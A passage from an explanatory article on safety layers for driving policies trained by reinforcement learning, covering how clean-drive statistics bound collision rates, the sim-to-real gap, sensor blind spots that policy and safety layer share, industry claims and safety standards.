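The time the check takes cancels that saving. At that layer's 5.46 seconds per training step, a trillion steps in sequence would take about 170,000 years. A rule that needs much less computation might be fast enough for GIGAFLOW, but a layer that computes reachable sets could only be added after training.

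A layer added after training can prevent only the collisions that the trained policy would still have. If Cusumano-Towner and colleagues classified the Waymax crashes correctly, a layer could have prevented at most about five of the 187, and it might have caused others by braking unnecessarily. None of the three large-scale studies in the table reports results for its policy both with and without an intervention layer, so the benefit of adding one to a well-trained policy is unknown.

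A safety layer is likely to be more useful in situations that were rare in the policy's training. Cornelisse and colleagues took 13 scenes in which every car had reached its goal without a collision and moved the goals behind the cars. Only 53.5 percent of the cars then reached their goals, and 10 percent collided. Fine-tuning on these scenes for 15 minutes raised the success rate to 100 percent, but the researchers first had to know about the problem. A check based on distances and braking does not depend on how common a situation was in training, though it still has to cover the manoeuvre required, such as a U-turn.

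Human drivers are another source of unfamiliar situations. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies can drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people. Two cars running the same policy may follow a convention about which goes first at a narrow gap, while a human driver expects something else. A safety layer that assumes the worst about the other driver can stop the car in time, but it also makes the car wait more often.

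A car still needs a safety module if it is learning where a crash would do real harm. Practicing in a simulator first makes a collision less likely when that learning begins, but it does not enforce the kind of constraint Kushwaha and colleagues describe for driving, which aims to prevent every collision, even during learning. A finished policy also needs a module if the requirement is a proof of safety instead of a low measured collision rate.

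### Fifty clean drives

A test with no collisions does not show that the collision rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the drives are independent, the probability of n drives without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a system that completes 50 drives without a collision could still have a collision rate of up to about 6 percent. The 2020 lane-change system had 50 test runs, so this limit would apply even if none of them had ended in a collision. A thousand drives without a collision lower the limit to 0.3 percent.

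To show with the same confidence that a car crashes less than once in 829,000 kilometres, testers would need to drive it about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash. GIGAFLOW simulates that distance in about 20 minutes. However, the result would apply only to the simulated traffic, and simulating more kilometres would not make that traffic more realistic.

The rule also requires independent trials. Fifty drives that start from the same position in the same traffic may amount to little more than one. Likewise, a thousand drives with one trained policy measure that policy and not the method that produced it, because another training run could turn out differently. If five training runs all produce safe policies, the chance that the next one will not could still be as high as 45 percent. (With so few trials, the exact formula is needed, because 3/n would give 60 percent.)

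Comparing two versions takes even more driving than testing one. If a layer cuts the collision rate from 1 to 0.5 percent of drives, researchers need about 4,700 independent drives with the layer and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Running both versions on the same scenarios usually reduces this number, because differences in scenario difficulty then cancel out.

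### What a fair test needs

A convincing study of a safety module would have these controls:

- The same policy drives the same scenarios with the layer on and with it off, and so does a policy trained without the layer.
- The results include the intervention rate, the success rate and the number of collisions behind each percentage. A simulator can also rewind to the moment of an intervention and continue without it, which shows whether the intervention prevented a crash, caused one or made no difference. Guan and Li did this for individual corrections in their red-light scenario.
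- The researchers train each version with several random seeds and report the result for each seed. Five is common, though it gives only a rough idea of how much training runs vary.
- The test uses traffic that the policy did not train on, with different driver behaviour as well as different roads. A policy trained among IDM vehicles could face recorded drivers, forced cut-ins and slow reactions. Cornelisse and colleagues released their self-play drivers partly so that others could use them as test traffic.
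- The baseline trains until its collision rate stops falling, with the same amount of tuning as the proposed method. Otherwise, the module may only be making up for a lack of practice.
- The researchers decide before the test which collisions count, and report all of them alongside those they consider the car's fault.

Wang's motorway study meets more of these conditions than most. It compared success rates with and without the layer, first on the recordings and then in SUMO, and the two tests gave opposite results.

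## How much of this carries over to real roads?

In December 2025, a policy trained only in the CARLA simulator drove a Ford van along two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. To prepare, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, replaced the simulator's inputs and controls with ones available on a real van, and retrained and retested the policy in CARLA after each change. The policy succeeded on 57 percent of test drives when it had the simulator's exact overhead map and direct control of the simulated car. Success fell to 37 percent when it had to issue speed and curvature commands for a separate controller to carry out, and to 27 percent when a map computed from one front camera replaced the exact map. These figures are rough because there were only ten test routes, but the changes apparently cut the policy's success rate by about half before it left the simulator.

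### What a simulator leaves out

Most of the safety layers described so far received exact positions and speeds. Huang and colleagues measured how closely a map built from camera images matched the exact map. For each type of object in 200 simulated frames, they divided the area that both maps marked as that type by the area that either map marked, so a perfect match scores 1. The road scored 0.35. Vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights each scored below 0.01, because the method places objects only approximately and small ones often cover too few pixels. In 30 test drives with the camera map, the policy ran a red light in 13 and collided in nine.

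Delays also matter. The van's computer took 27 milliseconds to turn an image into a command, well under its limit of 50, but that figure excludes the time to capture the image and send the command to the vehicle. At 30 metres per second, an unmodelled delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 9 metres, almost all of the 9.6-metre gap that the Munich lane-change layer required at that speed.

Tyre grip limits braking to roughly the friction coefficient times 9.8 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) therefore needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road (with a typical coefficient of 0.8), 20 metres on a wet road (0.5) and 100 metres on ice (0.1). Many simulators use a kinematic model, in which the wheels always roll in the direction they point and never slide. This is a good approximation at low speeds, but it fails in the emergencies that a safety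 layer is meant to handle.

The hardest thing to simulate is how people respond to the car. If a safety layer always yields, other drivers may learn to cut in, and pedestrians may step out more readily. The layer would then face more dangerous situations than it did in testing. Neither replayed traffic nor the usual driver formulas include this learning.

### A pedestrian the detector misses

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second at dusk, and a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans 25 metres ahead (all numbers here are invented). The failure passes through the system as follows:

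1. The camera records the pedestrian, but the detector gives her a confidence of 0.3. Its threshold is 0.5, so it discards her.
2. The policy receives a state that contains the vans and an empty lane. It proposes keeping the same speed.
3. The layer finds no obstacle within the car's stopping distance and approves the action.
4. One second later the pedestrian is 11 metres away, and the detector's confidence rises above the threshold.
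5. The layer rejects the next proposal and orders full braking at 8 metres per second squared. The brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, when 8.2 metres remain. The car hits her at about 8 metres per second, or 29 kilometres per hour.

If the detector had found her at once, the car would have stopped with 10 metres to spare. The policy's action was reasonable for an empty road, and the layer applied its rule correctly. In the earlier notation, the layer computed φ(ŝ, a) = 1, where ŝ is the perceived state, but the safety proof requires φ(s, a) = 1 for the true state s.

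The intervention rate doesn't reveal this kind of failure. The layer approved every action during the critical second, so the log for that second looks the same as one from a drive along an empty street.

### When policy and layer share a blind spot

A safety layer can catch the policy's mistake only if the cause of the mistake does not also affect the layer. The layer can step in when the policy misjudges a gap that both have measured correctly. But if both read their obstacles from the same list, neither can respond to an obstacle missing from it.

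The safety layer on the van in Madison relies partly on the same information as the policy. It brakes if the vehicle strays more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre, but it calculates that distance from the camera map that the policy uses. If the map puts the lane in the wrong place, the policy may follow the false lane while the layer measures no deviation. The layer also has checks that do not depend on the map, and brakes if the camera stops sending images, the vehicle leaves a permitted area, or the safety driver turns the wheel.

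*Autonomous Driving just became safer*, Virtual Vehicle Research's summary of a project on a test robot, describes software that runs two copies of each critical task, one slightly behind the other. This can reveal a computing fault that affects one copy, but if both copies receive the same sensor data, they will miss the same pedestrians.

A safety module helps more when its sensors are separate from those of the controller it overrides. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a factory where ceiling cameras track a mobile robot and the workers around it, and a controller uses those positions to plan the robot's path. Separate obstacle detection triggers safety stops that override the controller, so the robot can still stop for a worker the ceiling cameras miss.

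The benefit of a second system depends on how often both systems fail together. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if the radar also fails in a tenth of the cases that the camera misses, for example because a parked van hides the pedestrian from both, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher, even though each system is as accurate as before. Two neural networks trained on the same recordings can also fail together, even with different sensors, if the recordings don't include, for example, a person on crutches.

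Independent sensing also adds false alarms. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it brakes for both systems' false alarms. Requiring the two systems to agree would remove most false alarms, but then the car wouldn't brake if either system missed a real obstacle.

### Tests on physical vehicles

The SPIDER is a four-wheeled robot that Virtual Vehicle Research, a company in Graz, built for testing driving software. *Reinforcement learning for safety-critical control of an automated vehicle* (2023) describes a PPO controller that drives it along a fixed path and around obstacles. The policy picks one of 121 combinations of acceleration and steering. The reward rises when the robot follows the path at the right speed and falls when it heads for a nearby obstacle or crashes. A second control unit checks the resulting speed and turning commands before they reach the motors,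 and a separate function applies the emergency brake if a collision is imminent.

The SPIDER's design is a useful model of an intervention layer, but its published results come only from the training simulation and provide no measured evidence of how safe a PPO policy is on a physical vehicle. Without obstacles, the robot came within a metre of 94 percent of 50 points on its path. With one obstacle on the path, it kept at least 0.75 metres away but swerved so widely that it reached only 14 percent of the points. The engineers had not finished installing the policy on the robot when the paper appeared. A later summary by Virtual Vehicle Research describes deploying both the policy and the collision-avoidance function on the intended hardware, but gives no speeds, test site, obstacles or intervention counts.

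The Madison trials are better documented, although they used policies trained with SAC instead of PPO. On 23 December 2025, Huang and colleagues tested two policies in three situations, 20 times each. The safety layer limited the van to 15 kilometres per hour, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. Both policies had been trained with a reward based on how well camera images matched written descriptions such as "clear road". One was also penalised during training when a larger model detected a specific hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing.

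| Situation | Successes with the hazard penalty | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in four of 20 trials with the better policy and in 16 trials with the other. The better policy's result is compatible with a true intervention rate between about 6 and 44 percent. The automatic layer was active throughout, so when the driver intervened, he or she prevented violations that the layer had not. Huang and colleagues report no comparison with the layer switched off, so the layer's own contribution is unknown.

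The van succeeded more often on the street than the same kind of policy did in CARLA because its tasks were much easier: short, slow and isolated from dense traffic. A vehicle that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 2 metres from 15 kilometres per hour, but needs about 24 metres from 50 kilometres per hour. In four CARLA towns where the policy had not trained, success fell to between 0 and 10 percent. Huang and colleagues therefore present the trials as a proof of concept and say they do not demonstrate general driving ability.

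Another approach is to train on the real vehicle, which removes the gap between simulated and real dynamics. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li and colleagues let a person take over to correct the vehicle as it learned. During the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved highly randomly and the person took over often. By 80,000 steps it completed its route without help, and it then drove a second route that included a stationary vehicle. Evans, Betz and colleagues replace the person with a supervisor based on a model of the vehicle, which monitors the policy while it learns on the road surface it will use. The supervisor depends on the accuracy of that model, so it brings back some of the gap between modelled and real dynamics.

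Researchers have run a few direct tests of safety methods on smaller robots. *SPiDR* (2025) examines whether a policy that meets a cost limit in simulation still meets it on hardware. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other properties during training, but a policy trained this way may still have higher costs in reality than in simulation. *SPiDR* reports that its own method stayed within its limits on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, but the evidence is five trials on the car and ten on the four-legged robot.

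In *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a supervisor switches a small rover between a learned policy and a conventional planner. The rover drove through university corridors and halls among pedestrians, nine times with this system and nine times with the planner alone. A person could take control at any moment. The combined system tended to oscillate more because of the switching. This is a nuisance at walking pace, but it could make a car unstable on a wet motorway.

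None of these tests put a PPO policy in a full-size car in ordinary traffic and compared it with and without an intervention layer.

### What companies say they use

Carmakers and their suppliers publish descriptions of safety layers, but these are company statements and rarely include test results. NVIDIA's documentation describes a module called Safety Force Field, which assigns a safety procedure to the car and to each obstacle the car has perceived. The module then predicts whether any of them would still collide after carrying out those procedures. For each predicted collision, it sets a limit on the car's controls, and it corrects the current command if that command breaks a limit.

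The module would not impose a limit for the undetected pedestrian. It acts on control commands regardless of how the planner was trained, so its description is not evidence that NVIDIA has tested it with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes Halos, a wider system announced in March 2025 that combines hardware, software and what the company calls an algorithmic safety layer. NVIDIA says its architecture uses diverse and redundant computers, sensors and software, which is the right kind of protection against blind spots that components share. However, the report does not quantify how often the redundant parts fail together. It also describes a move to end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a path. Such a model does not have to produce a list of obstacles, so a layer that checks its path needs its own perception.

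Mobileye presents RSS as a limit on what its driving software may do, but RSS can only calculate a safe distance to vehicles that the car has detected. The company has also described two separate perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If their errors are largely independent, using both would address this weakness. It is unclear from these claims whether Mobileye trained its current planner with reinforcement learning.

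A layer can also fail because its rules leave out a danger. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software after some of the cars, despite whatever checks they ran, drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. A check for collisions alone would probably approve that manoeuvre, since the lane is clear until a child runs out. To prevent it, the car must recognise the bus and its lights and apply a traffic rule that does not depend on the distance to the nearest object.

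### How many miles without a fatal crash?

In the United States, 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive

3 / (1.10 / 100,000,000) ≈ 273 million miles

without a death to support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that its rate is below that figure. With the 2024 rate of 1.19, the distance would have been 252 million miles. The safer human drivers become, the more evidence a self-driving fleet needs.

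The official rate counts deaths, and some crashes kill several people. If a fatal crash causes 1.1 deaths on average (an assumed figure), the rate is 1.0 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the required distance is 300 million miles. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover that in six years. One fatal crash, whoever was at fault, would raise the required distance to about 474 million miles. Showing that the fleet has fewer than half as many fatal crashes per mile would take 600 million miles without one.

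Two corrections work in opposite directions. A crash between two cars counts once in the national total but appears in both cars' records. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average (again assumed), the right comparison for a fleet is 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and 200 million miles are enough. But the national figure also includes motorways, rural roads, old cars and drunk drivers. A robotaxi that stays on city streets in good weather should have a lower rate than the average, so it needs a stricter target and more miles to test it.

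These calculations also assume that the system stays the same. After a software update that changes how the car drives, the earlier miles are weaker evidence of its present risk. An update that fixes one fault can introduce others, as happened with the fine-tuned driving models. Developers who release new software every month can't restart a six-year count each time, so they have to support their safety claim with other evidence, such as rates of less serious crashes and tests of individual components.

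### What safety standards ask for

The international standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, a subject called the safety of the intended functionality. In the pedestrian example, the camera, computer and brakes all worked, but the car still hit someone because the detector was not good enough at dusk. Developers who follow the standard look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They test known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

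A low collision rate in simulation helps with the first of these tasks but does little for the search. If the simulator never produces a low sun behind a pedestrian, a million simulated drives will not reveal how the detector handles one. Searching deliberately is more productive. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* trains a program to find human movements that end in a collision with the factory robot. It excludes collisions where a person walks into the stationary robot or runs into it from behind, because these reveal no fault in the robot. This search is still limited to what the simulator can represent.

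UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. It does not set a collision rate that a car must achieve in simulation. For an intervention layer, the claim might be that the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out beyond its stopping distance. Supporting that claim would require detection rates at night and in rain, measured braking delays, a way to estimate tyre grip, and a plan for when a sensor gets dirty. Developers would also have to monitor whether the assumptions behind the claim still hold once the cars are in service.

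NVIDIA says that an American accreditation board has accredited its inspection laboratory for work on ISO 21448 and several other standards. The accreditation covers the laboratory's competence to inspect and does not establish that any particular car is safe.

### Comparing the car with a careful human

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a collision count alone doesn't show whether a car responded well. To judge the response, engineers can reconstruct a dangerous situation and compare the self-driving car with a reference driver, which is a simulation of how a careful and competent human would respond. Waymo (2026) does this with a model called ReD, short for Reference Driver. Waymo uses ReD for evaluation and doesn't describe it as approving or blocking a robotaxi's actions on the road.

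Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, explain how the model works. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo. At each time step, the model goes through the following stages:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from how large the vehicle appears and how quickly that apparent size grows. For a given closing speed, the growth is four times as fast at 50 metres as at 100, so the model may not notice a distant vehicle braking.
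2. It simulates many possible movements of the other vehicle. At first it favours those that follow the rules, such as staying in lane. Once the vehicle breaks a rule, the model also considers further violations.
3. It measures how badly its present plan suits these possible futures. Schumann and colleagues call this quantity surprise, and the model adds it up over time.
4. If the total stays below a threshold, the model continues with its plan. Above the threshold, it compares a limited number of new plans that brake, swerve or do both. It chooses the one that best combines progress, gentle control, staying in lane and avoiding a collision or making it less severe.

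The model's reaction time therefore varies with the situation. Surprise builds faster when a vehicle swings abruptly across the road than when one drifts over the line. The model also adds 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between the pedals. It can react too late to avoid a crash, as a person can, so a car that avoids a crash in which ReD collides has done better than the reference.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match how people behave when a vehicle ahead brakes and when an oncoming vehicle crosses into their lane. They then tested it unchanged on a third situation, in which a vehicle fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded and which manoeuvre they chose. The third test is stronger evidence because they had not fitted the model to that situation.

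Waymo has published a comparison of its driving system with NIEON, an earlier reference model that represents an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated 16 conflicts in which another road user had created the danger. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented ten. The researchers calculate that Waymo's system removed 93 percent of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84 percent for NIEON.

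NIEON is a demanding standard, since no real driver is always attentive. But the difference in prevented collisions comes from two cases, the researchers work for the company whose system they tested, and the test is itself a simulation. It also covers only responses to other people's mistakes, not dangers the robotaxi creates, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

Waymo says that ReD can also represent how a competent driver avoids entering a conflict, which would bring some of those earlier decisions into the comparison. In the published tests, however, the model assumes that the other vehicle does not respond to it. That assumption is reasonable for the last second before a crash but less suitable for a merge, where each driver watches whether the other will make room.
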